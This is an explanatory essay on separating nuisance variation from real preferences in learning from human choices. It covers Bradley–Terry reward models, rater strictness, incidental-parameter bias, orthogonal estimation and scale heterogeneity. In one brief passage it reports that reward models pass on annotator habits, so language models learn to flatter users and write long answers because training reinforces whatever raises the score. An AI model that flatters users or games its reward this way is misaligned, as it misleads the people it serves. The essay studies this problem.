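# Separating nuisance variation from value-relevant variation in learning human preferences

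## What is a nuisance, and what is a preference?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people want from their choices. Developers use it to train language models to give answers that people like. But choices are an imperfect record of what people want. Someone may pick an answer because it serves what they care about, because it came first on the screen, or because they were tired and had to pick something. A system that learns from choices ought to keep the first kind of influence and discount the other two. Statisticians have long worked on a similar problem. They use the term "nuisance parameter" for an unknown quantity that affects the data but isn't what they are studying. Preferences add a difficulty, because a nuisance in one person's choices may be what another person cares about most.

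Suppose two people ask an assistant how to work out the monthly payment on a loan. Both see the same long answer and short answer, and both choose the long one. One is an accountant who noticed a mistake in the short answer and does not care about length. The other is a learner who needs every step written out and would have found the short answer useless even if it had been right. The system records two identical choices, but next time the accountant should get whichever answer is correct, and the learner should get the one with all the steps.

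### From choices to a reward model

Developers collect choices like these in bulk, often from paid annotators. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Some interfaces also have annotators rate how much better it is, on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a binary label before training, which removes the difference between a strong preference and a faint one.

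A reward model turns these labels into scores. It assigns each answer A a number r(A), and the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. Developers fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. They do this by adjusting the scores to raise the sum of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the comparisons. The scores move a lot in response to pairs the model gets badly wrong and barely move for pairs it already predicts correctly with confidence.

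In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its title with Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show that when the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the model is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. In the loan example, suppose the long answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the short one. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the accountant puts a weight of 2 on accuracy and 0 on length, while the learner puts 0 on accuracy and 2 on length. The score gap is 2 for both, so both choose the long answer 88% of the time. If accuracy and length always rise together like this, the data can identify only the sum of the two weights, and more data of the same kind will not help. A comparison between a long wrong answer and a short right one would help a great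 deal, because the accountant would choose the long answer 12% of the time and the learner would still choose it 88% of the time.

Once fitted, the reward model is used in place of the person's judgement. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the average score. Developers usually subtract a penalty, so the algorithm maximises E[r] − τ·KL, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model of this type, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final stage, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Current recipes have many more stages, and some of them replace human judgement with answers that a program can check. Direct preference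 optimisation, a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model but still fits the Bradley–Terry formula, using the language model's own probabilities to supply the scores. It therefore has the same ambiguity about why people chose as they did.

### Four terms from statistics

The parameter of interest is the unknown an analyst wants to estimate, such as the weight the learner puts on length. Any other unknown in the same problem is a nuisance parameter. Nikulin's encyclopedia entry *Nuisance parameter* uses the standard example of testing a mean when the variance is also unknown. In preference data, the closest counterpart is the noise scale, which describes how random a person's choices are for a given difference in value. Liu and colleagues describe a common version in which each annotator has a multiplier β, so that P(A over B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))). A large β means the annotator's choices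 follow the scores r closely, and a β near zero means they are close to coin flips.

*Ancillary Statistics* (Ghosh, Reid and Fraser, 2010) defines an ancillary statistic as a function of the data whose distribution does not depend on the parameters of the model. If a timer ends the session, the number of comparisons a user answered is ancillary and carries no information about what the user likes. It does affect how far to trust the rest of the data, since choosing the long answer 7 times in 10 is much weaker evidence than choosing it 700 times in 1,000. If instead users who dislike long answers give up sooner, the count depends on their preferences and is not ancillary.

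A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Comparisons identify the gap between two scores but not their level, because adding 5 to every score changes no prediction. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a further limit for a model in which each answer has both an average score and a spread around it. Multiplying all the averages and spreads by the same positive number leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons alone cannot determine the unit in which value and noise are measured. To fix the unit, the paper uses judgements of single answers against two fixed thresholds.

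### Nuisance for which question, and for whom

An analyst divides the unknowns into quantities of interest and nuisances, and the division depends on the question being asked, not on the quantities themselves. Reid and Cox (2015), in *On Some Principles of Statistical Inference*, observe that the parameters of interest may well differ between phases of work on a single data set.

Whether a quantity is a nuisance depends on what one wants to estimate. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models an annotator who answers carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Someone fitting a reward model would treat η as a nuisance, but an employer deciding which annotators to pay more would want to estimate it. In *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), the reward function is both nuisance and target, because the method uses a rough first estimate of it as a nuisance input to produce a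 better one. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) studies language models that grade answers in place of people. Its target is the human reward and its nuisance is the judge's bias, but a team choosing a reliable judge would want to estimate the bias and would treat the human reward as the nuisance. Estimating the bias from the same data leaves less information about the human reward, and the loss grows as the two become harder to tell apart.

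Whether a feature of an answer is a nuisance or value-relevant also depends on the person. A feature is value-relevant for a person if it bears on what that person values, and a nuisance if it doesn't but may still sway their choices. Length is value-relevant for the learner. For the accountant it is at most a nuisance feature. It played no part in the choice above, though it might another time, if a long answer merely looked more thorough.

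### What moves a choice

Most of the reasons one recorded choice can differ from another fall under six sources of variation. The table shows how each source is usually treated and where that treatment is debatable.

| Source | Usual treatment | Contestable? |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the options | Signal, though developers often discount length and formatting | Yes, for length and formatting |
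| The person's values | Signal, though pooling averages out differences between people | Yes |
| Attention and error | Nuisance | Not for slips; yes for tiredness and stress |
| Presentation: order, wording, interface | Nuisance | Hardly for order; sometimes for wording and layout |
| The set of options shown | Nuisance, or no effect at all | Yes |
| Chance | Nuisance | Only where something else passes for chance |

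The treatment of features and values has the most evidence against it. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined cases in two data sets where annotators preferred opposite answers, and sorted them by cause. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in one data set and 44% in the other. Outright errors in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. A case could have several causes, and the researchers judged these themselves and agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, a method that treats the dissenting annotator as mistaken will often be wrong.

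Two annotators can consistently disagree even if they have the same values. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Each will answer consistently, so repeating the question will not expose the misunderstanding.

Lapses of attention and mistakes seem the safest kinds of variation to treat as nuisance, because a model shouldn't learn from a misclick. Both are common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. The effects of tiredness are harder to dismiss. A nurse who picks the shorter answer at the end of a night shift may be judging badly, or may want short answers at that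 hour, which is when the nurse will be using the assistant.

Such influences do not always average out, either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) models an annotator's scores as depending on a state such as stress, so the reward model learns from an average over states. More data will dilute the effect of states that vary independently around the person's settled view. But if poor working conditions push judgements in one direction for months, more data will only give a more precise estimate of the distorted average. The argument is mathematically sound, but the paper offers only a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and does not measure how large the effect is.

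Ghafouri and colleagues compared the same annotators' harmfulness ratings for differently worded requests. For three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it. That looks like a measurement failure, although the equivalence is the researchers' judgement, and a quick reader could mistake the second wording, which spoke of maximising power output, for an engineering goal. Layout is even harder to classify as a nuisance, because numbered steps that are decoration to the accountant are part of the explanation for the learner. Economists use the term "ancillary conditions" (unrelated to ancillary statistics) for features of the choice situation that they leave out of welfare judgements,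 and who gets to decide which features qualify is disputed.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which means that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is on offer. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* explains that this assumption cuts a model of M options from M! parameters, one for each possible ordering, to M. But people violate the assumption for good reasons. The book gives the example of a reviewer who has already read two similar papers and is less interested in a third. An analyst who assumes independence will read this sensible wish for variety as inconsistency. The book adds that treating such context-dependent preferences as irrational may put overburdened users at a disadvantage.

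The remaining source of variation is chance. The Bradley–Terry model gets its logistic curve by assuming that a random shock from a particular distribution is added to each option's value every time someone judges it. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may well have a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable. They also found an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and who probably had no preference about it to measure. The Bradley–Terry model represents both cases the same way, as a noisy score.

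### Two ways to be wrong

Treating a value as a nuisance removes it from the reward model. If a developer decides that length is a bias and removes its effect from the scores, the reward model no longer reflects the learner's reason for choosing long answers. More data does not fix this, because the correction will attribute every further choice of a long answer to bias.

If the reward model treats a nuisance as a value, the language model learns to produce it. For example, if the reward model attributes the accountant's choice to length, the language model learns to write long answers, even when the extra text is wrong or useless, because training reinforces whatever raises the score. Lambert lists several habits that can pass from annotators to models this way, including favouring wordy answers, giving too much weight to how an answer begins, and favouring answers that flatter the user.

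Correcting for a nuisance can remove a real preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists "verbosity bias" among the common errors in preference data and suggests evaluations that control for length. The same section notes that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Both remarks are right, but they apply to different people. If length biases one user's judgement but matters to another, controlling for it in both cases will discard the second user's preference, and controlling for it in neither will keep the first user's bias.

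The same problem arises in deciding which annotators to trust. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a data set on harmful requests, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half had rated the requests about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. The less consistent annotators may have had no settled view, in which case keeping them adds noise to a safety judgement, or they may have seen two sides to hard cases, in which case dropping them erases an opinion. The scale may also explain part of the gap, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtering would produce a better reward model.

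## How does statistics remove quantities of no interest?

Many assistants collect a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer instead of a choice between two. Some raters approve more easily than others, so a raw approval rate depends on who judged the answer as well as how good it is. If the goal is to learn which answers are better, each rater's strictness is a nuisance parameter, and there are as many of these as there are raters. Standard ways to handle such a parameter include subtracting it, conditioning on something that makes it cancel, setting it to its best-fitting value, averaging over it, and building an estimator that is barely affected by errors in estimating it. Each method requires an assumption, and most discard data.

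To see the differences, suppose rater r approves item i with probability σ(q_i − b_r), where q_i is the item's quality and b_r is the rater's strictness. Answer A has a quality of ln 3 (about 1.1) and answer B has a quality of 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A has a 75% chance of beating B. The table shows what three raters would do. A "split verdict" means the rater approves exactly one of the two answers.

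| Rater | Approves A | Approves B | Only A | Only B | A's share of split verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (b = −ln 3) | 90% | 75% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 75% |
| Middling (b = 0) | 75% | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 75% |
| Strict (b = ln 9) | 25% | 10% | 22.5% | 7.5% | 75% |

### Subtracting it

If raters give scores on an open-ended scale and a strict rater takes the same amount off every score, each score is q_i − b_r plus random error. Subtracting a rater's score for B from the same rater's score for A removes the strictness b_r and leaves q_A − q_B plus error. *Discrete Choices with Panel Data* (Arellano, 2003), a review of methods for repeated yes-or-no choices by the same people, uses this linear case as a benchmark. In the linear case, differencing works regardless of how the offsets are distributed across people, and two observations per person are enough.

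Subtracting the scores removes their general level along with the rater's strictness, so we cannot tell from the difference whether A and B are both excellent or both useless. The errors in the two scores also add up, which doubles the variance if they are independent. The method also depends on a constant offset. If a rater is strict about medical answers and relaxed about recipes, subtracting a recipe score from a medical one leaves part of the strictness behind.

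With approvals, subtraction fails even when strictness is constant, because the logistic curve flattens towards both ends. In the table, the middling rater approves A 25 percentage points more often than B, but the lenient and strict raters approve it only 15 points more often.

### Conditioning on a split verdict

The last column of the table suggests a better method, since A's share of the split verdicts is 75% for all three raters. This is not a coincidence of the numbers. Assume that a rater's two verdicts are independent once the qualities and the strictness b are fixed, and write N for the product (1 + e^(q_A − b))(1 + e^(q_B − b)). Multiplying the chance of approving one answer by the chance of rejecting the other gives

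P(only A) = e^(q_A − b) / N

P(only B) = e^(q_B − b) / N.

Now keep only the split verdicts. The chance that A is the approved answer is P(only A) divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels:

P(A | exactly one approved) = e^(q_A − b) / (e^(q_A − b) + e^(q_B − b)).

Every term that remains contains the factor e^(−b), so that cancels too:

P(A | exactly one approved) = e^(q_A) / (e^(q_A) + e^(q_B)) = σ(q_A − q_B).

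This is the Bradley–Terry formula, and it has no term for the rater. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) credits the derivation to Andrich in 1978. Andrich considered two candidates who sit the same test, in the case where exactly one of them passes. Their abilities correspond to the answers' qualities, and the difficulty of the test corresponds to the rater's strictness.

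The cancellation works because, in this model, the number of answers a rater approves is a sufficient statistic for strictness, meaning that once that number is known, the rest of the rater's verdicts carry no further information about b. Few other models have such a statistic. Arellano explains that the cancellation depends on the logistic curve and fails with a normal curve, although the two look almost the same on a graph. He also describes a method by Charles Manski that doesn't need the logistic assumption. It chooses the feature weights that correctly predict the direction of as many split verdicts as possible. But it recovers only the relative sizes of the weights, needs at least one feature with an unlimited range, and converges more slowly.

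Conditioning also discards every pair in which a rater gives both answers the same verdict. That is half of the middling rater's pairs and 70% of the lenient and strict raters' pairs. The independence assumption can also fail. A rater who sees the two answers side by side may approve the better one and reject the other because of the contrast, and the split verdicts then exaggerate the gap between the answers.

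### Estimating every rater's strictness

Instead of discarding so many verdicts, an analyst could estimate all the strictness parameters along with the gap, usually by profiling. For each candidate value d of the gap, the analyst sets each rater's strictness to the value that best fits that rater's verdicts, then picks the d with the highest resulting likelihood. Maximising the likelihood jointly over the gap and all the strictness parameters gives the same estimate.

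With only two verdicts per rater, the estimate of d is wrong, and Arellano shows why. The best-fitting strictness is minus infinity for a rater who approved both answers and plus infinity for one who rejected both. In either case the verdicts have probability 1 whatever d is, so these raters contribute nothing here either. For a rater who approved only A, the best-fitting strictness is halfway between the two qualities. The approval of A and the rejection of B then each have probability σ(d/2), so the rater contributes 2 log σ(d/2) to the log-likelihood. A rater who approved only B contributes 2 log(1 − σ(d/2)).

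Apart from the factor of 2, that is the likelihood for a coin that lands on A with probability σ(d/2). It is highest when σ(d/2) equals A's share of the split verdicts. As the number of raters grows, that share approaches 75%, so d/2 approaches ln 3 and d approaches 2 ln 3 = ln 9. The estimated gap is then twice the true one, and the fitted model predicts that A will beat B 90% of the time instead of 75%. Adding raters makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it, because each new rater adds another unknown and only two verdicts to estimate it with.

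*Profile-score adjustments* traces the failure to the slope of the profile likelihood, which should average zero at the true value. In this example the average slope at the true gap is 0.75 − σ(½ ln 3), or about 0.12 per split verdict, so the likelihood is still rising where it should peak.

Economists call this the incidental parameters problem and trace it to a 1948 paper by Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott. Greene (2004), in *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models*, points out that people often cite that paper for more than it showed. Its only finding on small-sample bias was a side result that, with T observations per person, the estimated variance in a regression averages (T − 1)/T of the true value. Greene simulated other models to see what happens in them. For a logistic model with 1,000 people and a true coefficient of 1, the average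 estimates over 200 runs were as follows.

| Observations per person | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate (truth = 1) | 2.02 | 1.70 | 1.38 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.07 |

Raising the number of people from 100 to 1,000 did not reduce the bias. The estimated standard errors were also too small, so the results looked more certain than they were.

How much this matters for preference data therefore depends on how many verdicts each person gives. Strictness is easy to estimate for annotators who each judge thousands of answers, but not for a million users who have each left only two or three thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Doubling every gap leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, which makes the error easy to miss, but in training it has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the original model. Arellano describes a correction to the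 profile likelihood, from Cox and Reid in 1987, that makes the bias shrink in proportion to 1/T² instead of 1/T. This correction helps much more with ten verdicts per person than with two.

### Averaging over raters

An analyst can also treat strictness as a random draw from some distribution and average over it. If g(b) is the density of strictness among raters, the probability of a rater's verdicts becomes

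P(verdicts) = ∫ P(verdicts | b) g(b) db.

A Bayesian would call g a prior. Economists usually call this approach a random-effects model and estimate the mean and spread of g from the data. The model uses every verdict, including the unanimous ones, and no longer has a separate unknown for each rater.

But the analyst has to know the shape of g and how strictness relates to the items each rater sees. If a company sends its hardest medical questions to its strictest raters, a model that assumes strictness is unrelated to the questions will attribute some of the low approval to the answers. *Nonlinear panel data analysis* notes that relaxing such assumptions brings back the incidental parameters problem. Arellano describes a trade-off in which assuming less about how people differ usually means assuming more about the choice curve.

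Greene simulated data in which the assumption is false. Each person's offset was correlated with the features under study, and the true coefficient on each of the two features was 1. The model used a normal curve, which ruled out conditioning.

| Method | 3 observations per person | 8 observations per person |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the offsets | 0.42 and 2.63 | 0.25 and 2.29 |
| Estimate every offset | 1.87 and 1.77 | 1.33 and 1.24 |
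| Ignore the offsets | 0.95 and 0.66 | 0.80 and 0.60 |

Averaging did worst by a wide margin, and with three observations per person it was better to ignore the differences between people. This result comes from a single simulation, with a correlation that Greene built in. If raters receive their items at random, the correlation disappears and averaging becomes much more attractive.

### When strictness is a value

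So far we have assumed that strictness is a nuisance, but a rater may be strict for a good reason. One who rejects nine in ten answers about drug doses may believe that most of them are unsafe to act on. Conditioning removes this opinion as completely as it removes strictness that comes from temperament, because b_r cancels whatever its cause.

Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, faced this problem when they built a data set of decisions in mental healthcare. For 57 questions about triage and documentation, such as whether to admit someone against their will, eight clinicians scored each of five possible answers from 0 to 100 for how valid it was. Some clinicians accepted many answers and others few, and the researchers assumed that most of this variation reflected legitimate differences in expert judgement. They then converted the scores into comparisons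 between answers and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an offset and a slope for each clinician.

Converting scores to comparisons removes most of what a clinician's general scoring level could reveal. A clinician who scores two options at 90 and 60 gives the same comparison as one who scores them at 30 and 0. The comparison is enough to work out which option is better, but it omits important information if the question is whether either option is good enough to act on, because the second clinician may think that neither is.

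Conditioning can also remove too little. Suppose raters differ in how much they care about some feature x, such as length, so that the chance of approval is σ(q_i + w_r x_i − b_r). Going through the same steps as before gives

P(A | exactly one approved) = σ(q_A − q_B + w_r(x_A − x_B)).

Conditioning removes the offset b_r but not the rater's own weight w_r. The weight drops out only if the two answers have the same length, and a data set made up entirely of such pairs would contain no information about who likes long answers. A rater's personal noise scale also remains after conditioning. So the method removes whatever a rater applies equally to every item, but leaves user-specific feature weights, such as the learner's liking for length.

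### Making errors in the nuisance matter less

Sometimes the nuisance is too complicated to cancel, and all an analyst can do is estimate it imperfectly. Orthogonal estimation limits the damage. Suppose a rating y depends on an answer's accuracy x and, in some unknown way, on the hour w at which the rater was working:

y = θx + f(w) + noise.

The parameter of interest is θ, the effect of accuracy. One way to estimate it is to estimate f, the effect of the hour, subtract it from the ratings and regress the remainder on accuracy. If easier questions tend to arrive in the morning, however, accuracy and the hour are related, and any error in the estimate of f directly affects the estimate of θ.

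The orthogonal version uses two predictions. The analyst predicts the rating from the hour, predicts accuracy from the hour, and regresses the leftover rating on the leftover accuracy. Suppose the two predictions are off by δ(w) and ε(w). The leftover accuracy averages zero at every hour, so it is uncorrelated with any error that depends only on the hour. If V is the variance of the true leftover accuracy, the estimate comes out in large samples as

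(θV + E[δε]) / (V + E[ε²]).

The errors affect the answer only through their products and squares, so if both are around 0.1, the shift is on the order of 0.01.

The general property is called Neyman orthogonality. In *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances*, Yu, Mehta and colleagues (2025) define a loss as orthogonal if, at the true values of the parameter of interest and the nuisance, a small change in the nuisance leaves the expected gradient with respect to the parameter unchanged to first order. They prove that stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains most neural networks, converges to a neighbourhood of the right answer when the nuisance estimate is imperfect. In their bounds, the size of that neighbourhood depends on the fourth power of the nuisance error if the loss is orthogonal, and on its square if it is not. Before constants, an error of 0.1 becomes 0.0001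 with an orthogonal loss and 0.01 without one.

Orthogonality requires a nuisance estimate that is already fairly good, preferably from separate data, so two thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are too few to estimate a rater's strictness. The source of the nuisance must also be recorded. The regression above can adjust for the hour but not for an unrecorded bad mood. Methods that learn from response times use the same kind of construction, and subtracting a length effect from reward scores is a rougher version of it.

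Even a perfect method can't recover information that the data do not contain. Fisher information measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby values of a parameter, and in large samples its inverse is the best achievable variance. With a nuisance in the model, the information forms a matrix with three distinct blocks. A is the information about the parameters of interest if the nuisance were known, D is the corresponding block for the nuisance, and C measures how far the two have similar effects on the data. When the nuisance is unknown, the information left about the parameters of interest is

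A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ,

which mathematicians call a Schur complement. The variance formula that Greene gives for a model with thousands of personal offsets has this form, with one deduction for each person.

For the weights on accuracy and length, the size of the loss depends on ρ, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the length gap across comparisons. In units where A and D are both 1, C equals ρ, and the information left about accuracy is 1 − ρ². A correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of the information. At 0.9 only 19% remains, and the developer needs about five times as many comparisons for the same precision. At 1 none remains, which is the situation of the accountant and the learner when longer answers are always more accurate.

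### Deciding what to hold fixed

Statisticians also use conditioning to describe correctly how precise an estimate is. The standard example, from Cox (1958), *Some Problems Connected with Statistical Inference*, involves two measuring instruments of different quality. *67 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (2025) gives a version in which a coin flip decides which of two scales to use. One scale is always right and the other is right half the time, so the procedure overall is right 75% of the time. But a person who knows that the coin picked the bad scale would be foolish to claim 75% reliability for the weight they have just read.

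The result of the coin flip is an ancillary statistic, since it affects how far to trust the reading but is unrelated to the weight itself. Under the conditionality principle, inference should be conditional on an ancillary statistic when there is one. According to *Six Statistical Senses* (2022), the conditional test loses some statistical power on average over both instruments. However, the conclusion is of the same quality whichever instrument the coin picked. I think this trade-off is worthwhile for anyone who has one particular reading to interpret.

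The principle applies to preference data. Suppose a platform sends each comparison at random either to a specialist who always picks the better of two options or to a distracted worker who guesses and is right half the time. A developer who pools the labels and treats them all as 75% reliable gives weight to guesses and too little weight to the specialist's answers. Recording who made each judgement avoids both errors.

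The set of comparisons that a person sees is ancillary if the platform assigns it at random. Lamparth and colleagues gave their clinicians questions at random and shuffled the order of the options, so the questions a clinician happened to see reveal nothing about that clinician's views. Ordinary users choose their own prompts, and their choices often reflect what they value. The probability of everything a user does splits into two factors:

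P(prompts, choices | values) = P(prompts | values) × P(choices | prompts, values).

When prompts are randomly assigned, the factor for the prompts does not involve the user's values, so dropping it loses no information about them, but this is no longer true when users write their own prompts. A user who keeps asking for every step of a calculation has revealed a good deal about their taste in answers before choosing between any. An analyst who looks only at the choices discards that evidence. One who also averages over users' values, assuming they are unrelated to the prompts, risks the kind of bias that Greene found.

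There can also be more than one ancillary statistic to condition on, a problem Debabrata Basu studied in the 1950s. *Maximal Ancillarity, Semiparametric Efficiency, and the Elimination of Nuisances* (2026) explains that maximal ancillaries, those that no further ancillary information can extend, typically exist but are not unique. *A Unified Scientific Basis for Inference* (2012) illustrates this with a sample of people classified by sex and phone ownership.

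A similar example applies to an assistant. Suppose a third of its users are beginners, half use a phone, and the unknown is how strongly the two are associated. In a random sample, the number of beginners and the number of phone users are each ancillary, but the two together are not. In a sample of one person, for example, they show whether that person is a beginner and whether they use a phone, which is all the data. Now suppose a sample of 12 contains 6 beginners instead of the expected 4. If the true association is close to zero, the sample is 25% more informative than average when we condition on the number of beginners, but exactly average when we condition on the number of phone users.

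Two careful analysts could therefore follow the same principle and report different margins of error. Their best estimate would be the same, as in a related example in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets* (2021), where the likelihood is identical under either ancillary but the probability that the estimate is correct differs. Basu also showed that there is a single largest ancillary among those that can be computed from every maximal ancillary, according to *On Resolving Problems with Conditionality and Its Implications for Characterizing Statistical Evidence* (2022). That does not settle which maximal ancillary to use, and *A Unified Scientific Basis for Inference* favours choosing according to context. This seems hard to avoid in preference learning, since someone has to judge which facts about a session are mere circumstances.

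### Leaving the choice curve open

All the methods above that rely on the logistic curve are exposed if people do not choose that way. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, treats the curve itself as the nuisance. The model is

P(A over B) = Φ(r(A) − r(B)),

where Φ can be any curve that rises from 0 to 1. Direct preference optimisation is the special case in which Φ is the logistic curve. In both methods, with the usual KL penalty, an answer's score is a multiple of the logarithm of how much more probable the trained model makes it than the original model did, plus a constant for the prompt. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes the constant, and the unknown curve absorbs the multiple.

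Even if the curve can bend freely, the data can still determine the relative sizes of the gaps when there are three or more answers to a prompt and enough variety among them, because gaps have to add up. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 2, then A must beat C by 3. Doubling the gaps to 2, 4 and 6 keeps the sum correct, but squaring them to 1, 4 and 9 does not. Only the overall scale remains unknown, and the developer's limit on how far the model may move sets it.

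Kallus develops three ways to train a model without knowing the curve that relates score gaps to the chance of a win. Profiling finds the best-fitting rising curve for each candidate model. The orthogonal method estimates the curve and plugs it in, so that errors in the curve have only a second-order effect. The ranking method never estimates a curve. It pairs a comparison that the first answer won with one that it lost, and trains the model to give the won comparison the larger score gap. Learning can be slower without an estimate of the curve. In one case that Kallus works out, the error bound shrinks like n^(−1/12) for the ranking method and n^(−1/4) for the orthogonal method.

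In a simulation with 1,000 preference pairs, Kallus replaced the logistic curve with an even mixture of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions, as if half the judges leaned towards the first answer and half towards the second. All the methods did well when the shift was zero. As it grew, direct preference optimisation got worse, the profiling method held roughly steady, and the orthogonal method did best throughout. A small test with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model showed a similar pattern, except that ranking was the most stable of the new methods. That test used another reward model in place of human judges, so it shows robustness to the shape of the curve but doesn't show that people would prefer the results.

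The method still assumes one average reward for everybody, with random shocks that follow the same distribution for every prompt and pair of answers. A population of half accountants and half learners violates this assumption. If one answer is a unit more accurate and a unit longer than the other, both groups choose it 88% of the time. If it is two units more accurate and no longer, accountants choose it 98% of the time and learners 50%, for an average of 74%. Because the groups are the same size and their preferences mirror each other, a single reward that is a weighted sum of features must weight accuracy and length equally. The score gap is then the same in both cases, so no function of the gap can give both 88% and 74%.

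## Can a weak preference be told from a careless answer?

Suppose two users of an assistant each choose answer A over answer B about 60% of the time. One reads carefully and slightly prefers A. The other strongly prefers A but tends to click before reading properly. In the usual model, the chance of choosing A depends on the reward gap Δr and the noise scale s:

P(A over B) = σ(Δr / s).

| User | Reward gap Δr | Noise scale s | Δr / s | Chooses A |
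|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, mild preference | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Careless, strong preference | 1.6 | 4 | 0.4 | 60% |

Multiplying the reward difference Δr and the noise scale s by the same number does not change the model's predictions, so collecting more choices between answers A and B cannot distinguish a user with a weak preference from a careless one. Choices between other pairs of answers do not help either, as long as each user's noise scale stays the same across pairs.

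This does not always matter. If the careless user puts a weight of 8 on accuracy and 4 on length, the weights estimated from their choices are 2 and 1, so accuracy still matters twice as much as length. Hess (2026) explains in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* that a pure scale effect cancels from any ratio of two weights, so it doesn't change the trade-offs. Trade-offs are enough for an assistant that only has to find the best answer for one user. But a developer choosing one default for both users needs to know whose preference is stronger.

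The scale can also vary within one person. Suppose a user chooses consistently between recipes and erratically between medical answers. The user may care less about the medical answers, or may find them harder to judge. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) that this ambiguity arises separately for every prompt.

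Some carelessness is easier to detect. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, compare a fully attentive user who chooses A 60% of the time with one who always prefers A but pays attention only 20% of the time and otherwise flips a coin. The second user also chooses A 60% of the time (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6) but will never exceed 60%, however bad the alternative is, while a user with a large noise scale gets close to 100% once the gap between the answers is wide enough. A few comparisons with an obviously terrible answer would therefore expose the coin flips. Employers can plant such questions among an annotator's tasks, but Cai and Li point out that a platform collecting feedback on users' own prompts cannot control what users ask.

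### The same problem in choice modelling

Economists who study choices between products or journeys have argued about this question for decades. They often use mixed logit, a version of the logistic choice model in which the weights on each feature vary from person to person. They call the variation scale heterogeneity if one person's weights are all, say, half the size of another's, and taste heterogeneity if the ratios between the weights differ from person to person.

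Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, tried to estimate both how people's tastes differ and how randomly each person chooses. Their model gives each person individual deviations in taste and a scale that multiplies all the average weights. They compared it with simpler models on ten data sets of hypothetical choices, including medical tests, mobile phones, pizza deliveries and holidays. A model with varying scale beat ordinary mixed logit on all ten, by two criteria that penalise extra parameters. They took this as evidence that some people choose more randomly than others, but acknowledged that a difference in noise is observationally equivalent to a proportional change in all the weights.

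Hess and Rose argue in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the better fit does not show that the newer models separate scale from taste. A person's choices depend only on the product αβ, where α is their scale and β is their vector of tastes. A mixed logit that gives this product the right distribution directly will therefore make exactly the same predictions as a model with separate α and β. They conclude that the newer models fit better because multiplying two random quantities produces a more flexible distribution than the usual bell curve.

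Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, illustrate the problem with buyers of efficient appliances. Buyers who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap loans, which creates a positive correlation between the weights on rebates and loans. Buyers who dislike borrowing may want rebates instead, which creates a negative correlation. Differences in noise add positive correlation because they shrink or enlarge both weights together. If the overall correlation is 0.3, we can't tell from the choices how much of it is due to noise. Most versions of the generalized model allow only the scale to create correlation, so the estimated scale absorbs correlation from every source.

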